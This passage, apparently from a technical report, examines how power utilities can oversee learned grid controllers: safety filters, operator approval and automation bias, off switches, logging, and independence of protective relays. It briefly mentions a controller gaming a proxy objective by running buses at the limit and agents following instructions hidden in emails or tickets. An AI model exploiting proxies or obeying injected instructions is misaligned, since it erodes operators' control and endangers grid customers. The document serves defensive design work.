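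A utility can check whether the policy depends on the filter by running the policy in simulation with the filter off and counting the violations. If there are many, the filter is doing much of the controlling, and the utility should not count the policy and the filter as two separate safeguards. It would also need to disconnect the learned controller whenever the filter fails or is down for maintenance.

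## What human operators can and cannot catch

When a filter finds no safe action, or a utility disconnects its learned controller, control room operators take over the decisions. A utility may also rely on them to reject a bad proposal before it reaches the equipment. For either job, operators need time, attention and a source of information independent of the controller.

### NERC's white paper

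In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. The paper's main position is that human operators should have the final say on any AI-generated action. It distinguishes three modes of use: active control, in which the AI acts on the grid; co-pilot, in which it works alongside an operator; and decision support, in which it informs the operator's choice.

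With decision support, the operator has the final say because nothing happens until they act. In active control, the operator may learn of an action only afterwards, and can then only reverse it or switch the system off. Reversal doesn't always help, since it can't undo a 20-minute outage that customers have already had. A utility that adopts NERC's position has to decide, for each function, whether operators should approve actions beforehand or be able to reverse them afterwards.

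The white paper warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It also warns that operators can lose situational awareness, their running understanding of what the grid is doing and where it is heading. Losing that awareness makes automation bias worse, because an operator who has lost track of the grid has little evidence to check the machine's output against.

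AI alignment is the task of making a system pursue what people actually want from it. For a grid controller, this is largely the problem of proxy objectives, and approving actions one at a time is a poor defence against it. A voltage controller that cuts losses by holding buses at 1.049 per unit stays within the limits, so each proposal looks fine. The lack of margin shows up only in statistics collected over weeks.

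NERC does not appear to have turned its position into a requirement since then. Texas RE, the regional body that oversees NERC's standards in the ERCOT area, rates AI as a moderate risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 talk at Texas RE, Dziho (2026) called AI a tool, not a replacement for operators, and recommended human review and fitting AI into the existing NERC framework. NERC has recently acted more forcefully on AI data centres as consumers of electricity. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC took a proposal on such loads to federal regulators in November.

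### Seconds and minutes

In the earlier example of a lost power station, the frequency fell from 50 to 49 Hz in four seconds. An operator who needs two minutes to notice an alarm, find its cause and respond takes 30 times as long. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) describes sudden losses of demand, in which more than 1,000 MW of computational load dropped off the grid within seconds. NERC says such events can be too fast for operators. On the 50 GW system, losing 1,000 MW of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.125 Hz every second.

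Overloads leave more time because metal heats up slowly. As a rough model, a line's final temperature rise above the surrounding air is proportional to the square of its loading, and the line approaches it with a time constant $\tau$ of about ten minutes. As a fraction of the permitted rise, the temperature is then

$$\theta(t) = I_1^2 - (I_1^2 - I_0^2)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $I_0$ and $I_1$ are the loadings before and after the change, as fractions of the line's limit. Take the two parallel 1,000 MW lines again, each carrying 600 MW. When one trips, the loading of the other jumps from 0.6 to 1.2, and it reaches its permitted temperature after about nine minutes. If each had carried 750 MW, the operator would have three minutes. Nine minutes is enough to consider a proposal, and three may be enough if someone has already simulated it and no relay trips the line first.

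| Function | Time available | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a fault | Tens of milliseconds | Nothing during the event |
| Frequency support from batteries | About a second | Set limits beforehand, switch the controller off afterwards |
| Automatic generation control | A new command every few seconds | Watch the trend and take over |
| Routine voltage set-points | Minutes | Approve each action, at a high cost in attention |
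| Relieving an overloaded line | Usually several minutes | Approve an action that a program has already checked |
| Switching plan for the next day | Hours | Compare several plans or reject them all |

The grid keeps changing while an operator reviews an action. If a controller calculates an action from measurements at 10:00 and the operator approves it at 10:04, the control system should simulate it again before carrying it out.

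### Information and attention

People are most useful as a check when they know something the model doesn't. A case from PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, shows where this knowledge matters. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers as a precaution because the risk of cascading failures was high. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) explains that PJM's tools suited one contingency and one constraint at a time, but the storm had produced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and multiple constraints.

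A proposed method calculates how much load to shed to relieve all the constraints together, and uses machine learning to suggest alternative sets of distribution feeders to disconnect. It passed its tests, but participants in an internal discussion at PJM concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it. The operator could not redo the optimisation by hand in an emergency, but might know that one feeder supplies a hospital with a broken backup generator, or that a repair crew is about to return a line to service. A conventional program is better suited than the operator to confirming that the plan relieves the overloads.

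Approval also does not protect against a danger that the system fails to report. Dziho demonstrated this problem with a model that labels points on a 20 kV distribution network as normal or at risk of voltage trouble. In a test of 45 cases, 21 of them risky, the model caught 16 of the risky cases and raised two false alarms. An operator reviewing its 18 alarms could discard the two false ones, but would have no reason to look at the five risky cases the model had labelled normal.

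At-risk points were also far more common in the demonstration than they would be in a healthy grid. If only 10 of 1,000 points were at risk and the error rates stayed the same, the model would raise about 90 alarms, of which eight would be real. Operators who learn that most alarms are false will start to dismiss them. CIGRE already lists data overload and operators' growing cognitive load among the problems it hopes machine learning will relieve.

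A very reliable controller causes the opposite problem. If it makes a proposal every five minutes, operators receive 144 in a 12-hour shift, and checking each for two minutes would take 40 per cent of the shift. If one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, the control room receives one about every 35 days, and each of five crews receives one roughly every six months. Between dangerous proposals, operators approve thousands of good ones and reasonably conclude that checking rarely finds anything. This makes automation bias hard to remove by telling people to be careful. ERCOT hopes that machine learning will help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments, but some of the extra speed could come from operators checking less.

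Operators also tend to get their grid data from the same energy management system as the controller and its filter, so an incorrectly reported breaker position can mislead all three. The display can also fail unnoticed, as alarm software did in an Ohio control room before the 2003 blackout. A phone call to the substation or a second set of measurements would be a more independent check than another person looking at the same screen.

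### The case for acting without approval

Dalrymple argues that AI could respond to anomalies in milliseconds and notice warning signs that operators and current systems miss. He adds that operators do not know precisely how close they are to a blackout, so they keep large and expensive margins. He puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at more than £3 billion a year.

A person can't approve an action that has to happen within a second. Governors and relays already act that fast without approval, so a learned controller has to outperform conventional automation at that speed, not just react faster than a human. Over minutes and hours, a controller can save money by using its forecasts to hold less generation in reserve, and an operator usually has time to review its decisions.

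The main objection is that automation leaves operators with less practice for the decisions it can't handle. If the controller handles 99 per cent of decisions, an operator who used to make 144 in a shift now makes one or two. When the controller hands over control, the operator has to work out what it was doing as well as what the grid is doing. An operator taking over near the end of one of Malik's simulated line outages would probably inherit a grid with overloaded lines.

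Even with the mathematical guarantees and continuous monitoring that Dalrymple wants, it would still be difficult for a human operator to take over. The monitor is most likely to report that the grid no longer matches its model during a storm or after several failures, which is a very bad time to hand control of a large grid to someone who has only been watching it. A conventional fallback controller should take over first where one exists, and the handover to a person should start while the grid still has enough margin to give them ten minutes to understand the situation.

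### Language-model assistants

Most of the assistants now entering control rooms are built on language models, and operators use them mainly to look things up and prepare documents. PJM put its public manuals, tariff and operating agreement into a chatbot and tried it with some staff for several months. Walter and colleagues report that it was imperfect but could make staff much more productive. ISON's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from a network of system operators, lists similar assistants for desk procedures and protocols, and reports that researchers were still scoping automated decision support.

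In January 2026 the Midcontinent Independent System Operator announced that it would use Microsoft's AI technologies to run its markets and plan its system, according to RTO Insider's *artificial intelligence (AI)* page. Utilities in New York use various kinds of AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026). The state's regulators have begun to audit this use and are concerned that it creates new risks for critical infrastructure, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026).

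The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has a more ambitious design, eGridGPT. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it could combine a language model with other AI agents and a digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid). The paper also proposes using generative AI to match alarms with possible actions, and a dashboard that changes to fit the answer to an operator's question. The digital twin is a good idea because a conventional simulation can show that a fluent recommendation is wrong. The dashboard needs more care because, if the assistant chooses which measurements appear beside its own advice, the operator has less independent information that could show the advice is wrong. The ordinary fixed displays should therefore stay on the wall.

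As far as public descriptions show, none of these assistants can open a breaker or change a generator's output by itself. China's Qihang, which drafts operating tickets and places calls, probably comes closest, since an error in a ticket will be carried out if the dispatcher signs it without reading closely. A cautious utility could let an assistant read measurements, run simulations and write drafts, but give it no password for the control system. An agent that reads emails and outage tickets may follow an instruction hidden in one of them. Walter and colleagues warn that attackers can use carefully worded prompts to extract confidential data from such models and can corrupt their training data.

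After an incident, investigators need to know which data the system used, what it did and why. The expert whom Wilden quoted doubts that most utilities could piece this together. Good records would show the data and the actions, but the reasons are harder to establish. Walter and colleagues note that explaining a trained model's output can be difficult or impossible. A language model will generate an explanation when asked, but that text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Investigators can learn more by running the same model again on the same inputs, then changing one input to see whether the answer changes. That requires the exact version of the model, which a utility may not have if a supplier hosts the model and updates it without notice.

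### How to make approval work

An approval screen should show how close the grid would come to its limits. For a switching action, that means the highest line loading afterwards, the worst result of the N-1 check, the age of the measurements and what will probably happen if the operator does nothing. It should also show uncertainty, because a risky margin can look safe as a single number. Dziho's demonstration forecast of demand in Texas had a root-mean-square error of 670 MW. If a plan leaves 600 MW of spare generation and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, demand will exceed supply nearly one time in five.

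The system should log every decision with the inputs as the controller received them, the policy version, the controller's proposal, any correction by the filter, what the operator saw and how the operator responded. For a language-model assistant, it should also log the prompt, the documents the assistant retrieved and each tool it used. The logs can also reveal weak supervision, since operators who approve nearly every proposal within three seconds aren't checking them. Supervisors can test whether operators check proposals by planting bad ones in a training simulator and counting how many the operators reject.

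A utility needs to make someone responsible for reviewing the logs. PJM built dashboards to flag unusual bids in one of its markets, but relied on volunteers to watch them and had no procedure for acting on what they found. Walter and colleagues point out that a model can degrade so gradually that it is hard to say when to retrain it or fall back to another system. Larger changes also occur, as during the pandemic, when weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4 per cent on average between March and May 2020. A utility should decide in advance what level of error will make it disconnect the controller, because people who have come to depend on a system will find reasons to keep it running.

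Operators keep their skills by using them, so a utility could run the grid without the learned controller for one shift a month and rehearse sudden takeovers in a simulator. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the laboratory that developed eGridGPT, stresses a deep understanding of current system performance and the ability to adapt in real time, both of which are hard to maintain by watching. Practice also takes staff, and NERC's *RISC ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025) warns that the industry already faces a significant risk in finding skilled workers. A utility that justifies a learned controller by staff cuts may lose the people it needs when the controller fails.

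The off switch needs testing too. It should work when the controller's computer has frozen, so it can't depend on that computer responding to a command. Engineers also have to decide what the equipment does once the controller is disconnected. If the controller's batteries are supplying 800 MW and disconnecting the controller cuts their output to zero, the 50 GW system loses that power at once and its frequency starts to fall by 0.1 Hz per second. A better design holds the last safe output and reduces it slowly while the conventional controls take over. The utility should test this first in a simulator, then on the real grid on a quiet night, and again after every software update. *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, by Wills, summarises the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, which likewise calls for companies to understand an AI system before using it.

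## Protective relays and load shedding as an independent backstop

If a bad command gets past both the filter and the operator, the outcome depends on automatic equipment that mostly works without the control room. Protective relays trip circuit breakers when their measurements cross a threshold, and under-frequency load shedding disconnects blocks of customers when generation falls too far short of demand. A utility can count these as a separate safeguard only for errors they can detect, and only if the fault behind the bad command does not also disable them.

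### How relays detect a fault

Most faults are short circuits. A fallen tree, for example, can give current a path from a line to the ground. The current then rises sharply and the voltage near the fault collapses. Reno and Blakely write in *AI-Based Protective Relays for Electric Grid Resiliency* that protection generally has less than 0.25 seconds to remove a fault before it destabilizes the grid or damages more equipment.

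An overcurrent relay trips faster when the current is higher. On one common curve, the delay in seconds is

$$t = T \times \frac{0.14}{(I/I_s)^{0.02} - 1}$$

where $I$ is the measured current, $I_s$ is the pickup current, below which the relay never trips, and $T$ is a multiplier that the engineer sets. With a pickup of 400 A and $T$ = 0.1, a fault current of 4,000 A trips the breaker after 0.30 seconds and one of 800 A after 1.0 second. The difference matters on grids with many solar farms and batteries, because their inverters limit the current they feed into a fault. The same short circuit may then take more than three times as long to clear.

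A distance relay divides the voltage by the current to get an impedance, which is roughly proportional to the length of line between the relay and the fault. It trips if

$$\left|\frac{V}{I}\right| < Z_{set}$$

Suppose a line has an impedance of 40 ohms. Engineers typically set zone 1 to about 80 per cent of the line, or 32 ohms, with no deliberate delay. They stop short of the far end because a small measurement error could otherwise trip the line for a fault beyond it. Zone 2 reaches 48 ohms and waits about 0.4 seconds. Zone 3 might reach 100 ohms, past the end of the next line, and wait a second or more.

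A differential relay compares the currents at the two ends of a line, or on the two sides of a transformer. If both count as positive when they flow inwards, they cancel in normal operation. The relay trips when

$$|I_1 + I_2| > \max\left(I_{min},\ k\,\frac{|I_1| + |I_2|}{2}\right)$$

The second term allows for sensor errors, which grow with the current. With $k$ = 0.3, a fault elsewhere that sends 10,000 A through the line doesn't trip the relay even if the sensors disagree by 500 A, because the threshold is about 3,000 A. A fault on the line itself that draws 8,000 A from one end and 4,000 A from the other gives a sum of 12,000 A, far above the threshold of 1,800 A. On a long line this comparison needs a communication link between the ends, whereas basic overcurrent and distance relays need only local measurements.

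### Primary and backup protection

Every part of the grid has primary protection, which should isolate a fault quickly without disconnecting anything else. Backup protection, which covers a wider area and acts more slowly, clears the fault if the primary relay or its breaker fails. In the overcurrent example, engineers could give the next relay towards the power station the same pickup and $T$ = 0.2. It would then wait 0.59 seconds for a 4,000 A fault, leaving the breaker nearer the fault about 0.3 seconds to clear it first. Zones 2 and 3 of a distance relay provide backup for neighbouring lines.

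These settings assume a particular network. For example, when a fault is 5 ohms into the next line, the relay measures 45 ohms and backs up the neighbouring relay through zone 2. If a switching action connects a second source at the substation between the two lines, and this source feeds as much current into the fault as the first line does, the voltage drop over the last 5 ohms doubles. The relay then measures 40 + 2 × 5 = 50 ohms, which puts the fault in zone 3, and the backup takes at least a second instead of 0.4 seconds. A learned controller that rearranges substations could cause this without overloading any line, so the program that checks its actions should check relay settings too.

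Engineers judge protection by dependability, the certainty that it trips when it should, and security, the certainty that it doesn't trip when it shouldn't. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report from IEEE's relaying committee (PSRC), describes a trade-off between the two. A more secure relay tends to be slower or less sensitive, and a faster one tends to trip falsely more often.

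### Under-frequency load shedding

If generation falls far short of demand, the only fast remedy left may be to disconnect customers. Relays at substations measure the frequency and open the breakers of selected distribution feeders, with no command from a control centre. The regional version of NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* for the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada, which federal regulators approved in 2020, sets these steps for companies with a peak load of 100 MW or more outside Québec:

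| Frequency threshold | Total operating time | Share of load | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.5 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% | 6.5–7.5% |
| 59.3 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% | 13.5–14.5% |
| 59.1 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% | 20.5–21.5% |
| 58.9 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% | 27.5–28.5% |
| 59.5 Hz, slow stage | 10 s | 2–3% | 29.5–31.5% |

The slow stage of underfrequency load shedding acts when the frequency has stopped falling but stays too low. Smaller companies shed load in one or two larger blocks. An earlier version of NERC's continent-wide standard for underfrequency load shedding required the design to cope with a shortfall of up to 25 per cent of the load.

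If the earlier 50 GW system runs at 60 Hz and customers draw the full 50 GW, each main block is about 3.5 GW. According to the frequency equation, a sudden shortfall of 3 GW then lowers the frequency by 0.45 Hz per second. The frequency passes 59.5 Hz after 1.1 seconds and reaches about 59.37 Hz by the time the breakers open. Disconnecting the first block turns the shortfall into a small surplus, and the frequency recovers.

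With half the inertia, the frequency falls twice as fast and reaches 59.23 Hz before the first breakers open. By then it has passed the second threshold, and it recovers too slowly to stop the second block from tripping. The scheme disconnects 7 GW of customer load to cover a 3 GW shortfall. Both calculations leave out the governors, which would help a little. Load shedding therefore limits the damage from a controller's error, but it causes a large outage.

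Generators also have under-frequency relays to protect their turbines. The standard requires most of these relays to be set low enough that load shedding disconnects customers before the generators trip, since losing a generator would deepen the shortfall. For some older generators that can't meet this requirement, the standard calls for extra load shedding roughly equal to their average output.

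The relays can also operate when there is no shortage. When a substation full of motors loses its supply, the motors sustain a voltage as they slow down, and the falling frequency of that voltage looks like a grid emergency. Many relays therefore have an inhibit setting that blocks load shedding when the voltage is very low. NERC gives 0.70 per unit as an example of the voltage that such motors sustain, and warns against setting the inhibit so high that it blocks the relay in a real emergency. If a controller let voltage and frequency collapse together, the inhibit could block load shedding when the grid needed it.

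The amount of load behind each relay also changes through the day. The design percentages are based on peak demand, so they are only approximate at other times. Rooftop solar makes this worse. TRC Companies' *NERC Recommends Approaches for Underfrequency Load Shedding Programs* says generation on distribution feeders can affect these schemes significantly. If a feeder's customers use 10 MW while their solar panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting the feeder makes the shortfall 2 MW larger.

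### What independence requires

Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. For a learned controller and a relay, this means looking at everything they could share:

| Shared element | Example | How one fault affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Both use the same voltage sensor | A wrong reading causes a bad command and hides its effect from the relay |
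| Logic | The controller can block a trip | A wrong blocking signal disables the relay |
| Power supply | Both run on one substation battery | The relay is dead while the equipment holds the controller's last command |
| Communications | Commands and trip signals use one network | A flood of messages from the controller delays the trip |
| Settings authority | The controller can change relay thresholds | One error in the grid model produces a bad command and a bad threshold |
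| Software | Both contain the same supplier's code | The same bug stops both |

Software is the hardest of these to deal with. PSRC points out that hardware failures may be roughly independent, so a second identical relay helps if a component wears out. It does not help with a software fault, because both relays run the same program and fail on the same input. Utilities can reduce this risk by buying the two relays on an important line from different manufacturers, although both designs could still follow the same mistaken specification.

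Control over a relay's settings is easy to overlook because wiring diagrams don't show it. A relay may have its own sensors, battery and processor, but if the engineers who tune the controller can also change the relay's thresholds from the same computer, a stolen password or a wrong network model can make both the controller and the relay fail. The people responsible for protection should approve relay settings separately, and the controller's account should have no permission to change them.

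### The common-cause calculation

Suppose a learned controller creates one dangerous situation a year that only protection can stop, and protection fails 1 per cent of the times it is needed. If the controller's errors and the protection failures are independent, an uncontrolled event occurs at a rate of 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or once a century on average.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the controller's faults also disable the protection. Those faults always lead to an uncontrolled event, and the other 90 per cent do so 1 per cent of the time:

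$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$$

That is about once every nine years, or eleven times as often. In general, with $\lambda$ dangerous demands a year, a shared fraction $\beta$ and a failure probability $p$ for the remaining demands, the rate is

$$R = \lambda\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,p]$$

More reliable relays would hardly help here. If they failed on only 0.1 per cent of demands, the rate would drop from 0.109 to 0.101. Keeping the original relays but cutting the shared fraction from 10 to 1 per cent would lower it to 0.020.

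The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, but operating records suggest it is about the right size for ordinary faults. WECC, which monitors reliability in western North America, reports a misoperation rate of 4.3 per cent in its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* puts the 2024 rate in the central region at nearly 6 per cent. Most misoperations are unnecessary trips, however, and only six in WECC's quarter were failures to trip or slow trips. The three leading causes account for 38 misoperations, which at a rate of 4.3 per cent implies at least 880 operations, so the six failures were at most 0.7 per cent of operations.

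No comparable record exists for the 10 per cent, because too few learned controllers are in service to count how often their faults also disable protection. PSRC also finds the usual engineering methods for tracing failures very difficult to apply to software. A utility therefore can't show with statistics that the shared fraction is small, and has to remove the shared elements one at a time.

### What relays do not catch

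The calculation covers only situations that trip a relay when everything works. Many of the errors a learned controller could make don't produce one.

A grid can lose its N-1 margin while every measurement is normal, and relays don't detect this because they measure only the present state of their own part of the grid. For example, if two parallel 1,000 MW lines carry 750 MW each, no relay trips, even though the loss of one line would overload the other.

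Reserves can also run down without disturbing the frequency. Suppose that the 50 GW system keeps 2 GW of charged batteries in case it loses its largest power station, and a controller that maximises revenue sells the stored energy during the evening peak. The frequency stays normal until the station trips hours later, when the batteries are empty. If the other generators are also short of spare capacity, the frequency falls and load shedding cuts off customers, long after the controller sold the reserve.

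Some oscillations also stay inside the relay thresholds. Two voltage controllers that push a bus back and forth between 0.94 and 1.06 per unit, as in the earlier example, would not trip an overvoltage relay set at 1.10. Slow power swings between regions are even harder to catch, because engineers often block distance relays from tripping during these swings to avoid splitting the grid unnecessarily. Detecting a growing swing takes measurements from several places and a program designed to look for it.

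Small errors at many sites can add up to a large one. If a faulty software update makes 1,000 batteries each reduce their output by 2 MW, the grid loses 2 GW, but no site has a fault for its relays to detect. Something similar happened on the demand side in February 2025, when a transmission fault led data centres in the eastern North American grid to cut their demand by 1.8 GW, according to Utility Dive. Limiting how much capacity one policy controls and updating sites in small groups would protect against such errors more than better relays would.

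### Correct trips and hidden defects

Relays mainly protect equipment. *A review of machine learning applications in power system protection* (Porawagamage, Dharmapala and colleagues, 2024) stresses that relays act only after intolerable conditions arise, and that their purpose is to limit the damage and duration of a problem, not to anticipate it. A trip that saves a transformer can therefore be bad for the grid as a whole.

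A distance relay can trip a line that has no fault. On a 230 kV line carrying 1,000 A, the voltage from each conductor to the ground is about 133 kV, so the relay measures 133 ohms, which is outside the 100-ohm zone 3. If a controller's mistake lowers the voltage to 0.85 per unit and raises the current to 1,300 A, the impedance drops to 87 ohms. A simple relay that does not use the angle between voltage and current would respond as it would to a distant fault and trip after its delay. The line's power then moves to neighbouring lines, where currents rise and voltages fall further, and their relays may trip too. Past blackouts have spread in this way. Modern relays can use the angle to distinguish heavy load from a fault, if they are set to do so.

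A relay defect can also go unnoticed for years. A zone set too long does no harm until a heavy current or a nearby fault brings the measured impedance inside it. WECC lists incorrect settings as the leading cause of misoperations in late 2025, with 17 cases. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* finds that misoperations have historically made most cascading outages worse.

Stress tests many relays at once. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden defect, and a severe disturbance puts 20 of them close to their thresholds, the chance that at least one is defective is

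$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

This assumes that the defects are independent. A wrong setting that an engineer has copied to all 20 relays would be worse. The calculation also shows how a learned controller could weaken protection without altering it, by running lines closer to their limits for more hours of the year. Operation would stay within the limits every hour, but a larger share of disturbances would reach relays with hidden defects.

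### Machine learning inside relays

Researchers are now putting machine learning into protection itself. Reno and Blakely, both at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue that conventional relays can no longer cope with the complexity of modern grids, and that relays using machine learning could detect faults more intelligently and keep working locally when communications fail. They also recognize that the main difficulty is the rarity of serious events and the scarcity of training data. For unfamiliar events, they want a guarantee that the AI will always move the grid towards a more stable state. Existing proofs for neural networks are far from guaranteeing this on a large grid.

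Data is very scarce even for ordinary faults. PSRC cites about 2,000 faults a year on the 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage line owned by China's State Grid company, or one for every 310 kilometres. A relay on a 100-kilometre line would record about one fault every three years, so developers train mostly on simulations. PSRC also warns that if a major grid used the technology widely, a success rate of 99.9 per cent would still mean dozens of errors a day.

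Its report describes two applications already in use in 2023, and both limit the harm a mistake could do. One helps a relay decide when to reconnect a line. After lightning strikes one conductor, the relay disconnects that conductor for about a second and then tries to reconnect it. Reconnection fails if a weak arc, fed by the neighbouring conductors, is still burning. A small neural network recognises the arc from the voltage waveform, which in one example could have cut the waiting time from 1.2 to 0.5 seconds. The network's output is one of several weighted criteria. If all of them are wrong and the line reconnects too early, the fault persists and the relay disconnects the line for good.

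The other application searches for good distance-relay settings by simulating faults under normal conditions and after the loss of a component. It uses fuzzy logic and an evolutionary search, so it is closer to conventional optimisation than to a trained neural network. It runs before the settings go into the relay, so an engineer has time to check them.

### Learned fault detection in tests

A recent test shows why a high accuracy score is not enough. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple detector of unbalanced current with three detectors trained on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV line with two circuits. Each trained detector examined a 20-millisecond window of measurements and made a new decision every 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers set each threshold to allow false signals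 in at most one in 1,000 windows without a fault.

The AUC in the table is the chance that a detector scores a random window with a fault above a random window without one. A developed fault is one that has lasted beyond the first decision.

| Detector | AUC | Missed windows, developed fault | Missed windows, fault onset | Episodes with a false signal after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
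| Convolutional neural network | 0.9997 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.9993 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 16.8% |
| Unbalanced-current detector | 0.970 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 19.1% |

The three learned detectors have almost the same AUC, but logistic regression misses about 280 times as many windows of a developed fault as the decision trees do. The false alarms in the last column matter just as much. In at least one episode in nine, the detectors signal another fault after the faulty line has been disconnected, while the voltages and currents are still settling. A false trip at that moment would remove a healthy line from a grid that has just lost one. A relay could wait for several signals in a row before tripping, but it would then respond more slowly to real faults.

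A stricter threshold also reduces false signals but increases missed detections. When Oelhaf and colleagues allowed the decision trees only a tenth as many false signals, the share of episodes with a false signal after clearing fell from 11.3 to 1.6 per cent, while missed windows rose from 0.007 to 0.195 per cent. The decision trees are therefore still subject to the usual trade-off between security and dependability.

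The best detectors had a median delay below 1.5 milliseconds, and the trees and the neural network both signalled every fault within 40 milliseconds. But the unbalanced-current detector is not a complete conventional relay, so the test doesn't show that learning would improve on existing protection. The test also included no harmless disturbances that a relay must ignore, such as switching on a transformer. The detectors used perfectly synchronised measurements from eight locations, so in service they would depend on communications that a basic overcurrent relay doesn't need. The researchers say their results don't show that the detectors are ready for deployment.

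*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering four grids from 20 to 345 kV, found that testing under changed conditions can reveal failures that don't appear when test data resemble the training data. Models trained to detect faults on one grid transferred to another much better than models trained to locate them. Location matters because a relay that trips the wrong line disconnects a healthy line and leaves the fault connected. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) finds that only a minority of published studies test robustness under realistic conditions, so few would reveal such weaknesses.

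### Adaptive schemes and HARMONIE

Some protection acts on a whole region. A remedial action scheme, also called a special protection scheme, takes preset corrective actions when defined conditions occur, such as tripping a generator when a particular line opens. Engineers choose the conditions and actions from advance simulations, so the scheme works well for events they expected.

Machine learning could adjust such a scheme to current conditions. *Adaptive, Cyber-Physical Special Protection Schemes to Defend the Electric Grid*, by Hossain-McKenzie, Calzada and colleagues, describes a prototype from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and two utilities. The prototype learns from a year of operating data and updates the coefficients that determine when an existing scheme at the Jim Bridger power station arms itself. Engineers still design the scheme by hand. Adaptive settings can avoid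 unnecessary action when the grid is under less stress, because they don't have to suit the worst case all year as fixed settings do.

HARMONIE, a project of Sandia and Texas A&M University, aims to respond to disturbances that nobody defined in advance, including cyberattacks. A neural network uses grid measurements and communication network traffic to classify the situation as normal, a cyber disturbance, a physical disturbance or both. The scheme can respond by shedding load, rerouting data or changing how relays reach a decision.

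In an early test on a simulated nine-bus grid, the researchers had 50 two-minute recordings. When trained on 30 of them, the classifier had an AUC of 0.95 for cyber disturbances and 0.92 for physical ones. When trained on about a ninth of that data, its AUC fell to 0.52 and 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The final report, *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)* by Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), has a much better result. They trained a larger network on 600 samples from the nine-bus grid, each 32 seconds long, and it made almost no errors on the samples held back for validation. They caution against overinterpreting this result because the data set was small, they ran each simulation only once, and they had no independent test set. The samples also contained just one kind of cyberattack and one kind of physical disturbance,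 a line outage, so the result provides little evidence of how the network would handle the unpredictable events that the scheme is for.

The project also developed a voting method in which relays exchange measurements and agree on a common value. If one relay's report differs from another's own value by more than 10 per cent, the other relays can exclude the reporting relay until someone has checked it. In simulation, the method isolated a relay that was reporting false values during a load-shedding operation. The team also designed experiments in which an attacker would flood the communication network, but ran out of time to conduct them.

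A test on a 39-bus grid was also incomplete. The program meant to detect false data didn't work properly with the simulator, so the team assumed detection had succeeded and tested only the response, which rerouted data around the compromised substation. They did not try the neural network on this attack. Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues present HARMONIE as a supplement to preset schemes, which they say "will always play a crucial role".

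### The independence that learning gives up

Voting protects against one bad relay, but it makes relays that used to work separately depend on each other. A conventional relay next to a fault trips on its own measurements even if every other relay reports normal conditions. With voting, the other relays could exclude it because its reading differs by more than 10 per cent, even if it is the only one that is right. The designers recognise that the method needs exceptions for relays that add new measurements. A delayed message or a wrong classification could also affect several relays at once, the common-cause failure that separate relays were meant to avoid.

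Adaptive settings also reduce independence in another way. If the program that adjusts a scheme gets its data from the energy management system, a wrong breaker position in that system can cause errors in the controller, its filter and the protection. Adaptation may lower $p$, the chance in the earlier calculation that protection fails on an ordinary demand, while raising $\beta$, the share of controller faults that disable it. If $p$ falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent but $\beta$ rises from zero to 2 per cent, the rate of uncontrolled events rises from 0.01 to about 0.025 a year, even though the protection fails less often on ordinary demands.

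PSRC argues against replacing proven relays with learned ones unless the change is clearly justified, even though proven relays sometimes fail. It is unclear why a learned relay should do better if it uses the same measurements and patterns as a conventional one, and hard to know when it will fail if it uses patterns with no visible connection to the physics. The case for learning is strongest where conventional methods have known weaknesses, such as faults that draw very little current. The current from a broken conductor lying on dry ground may never reach an overcurrent relay's pickup, so even an imperfect learned detector could help.

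Porawagamage and colleagues suggest confining a learned relay to a region defined by well-understood physical quantities. For example, engineers could allow it to speed up a trip only when the measured impedance is inside zone 2. If zone 2 extended to 48 ohms, the breaker would open when the conventional relay sent a trip signal, or when the learned detector signaled a fault and the impedance was below 48 ohms. The learned detector could still cause a false trip inside that zone, but it could not block a conventional trip or disconnect a line because of a distant disturbance.

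Adaptive relay settings can be limited in a similar way. Engineers could prepare four groups of settings, check the coordination of each, and let the program choose among them but never write a new value. A conventional relay with fixed settings, its own sensors and no remote access would stay in service alongside the adaptive one. It would be slower and less sensitive, but an error in the learned controller or its data could not affect when it trips.

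## Grid failures involving conventional automatic control

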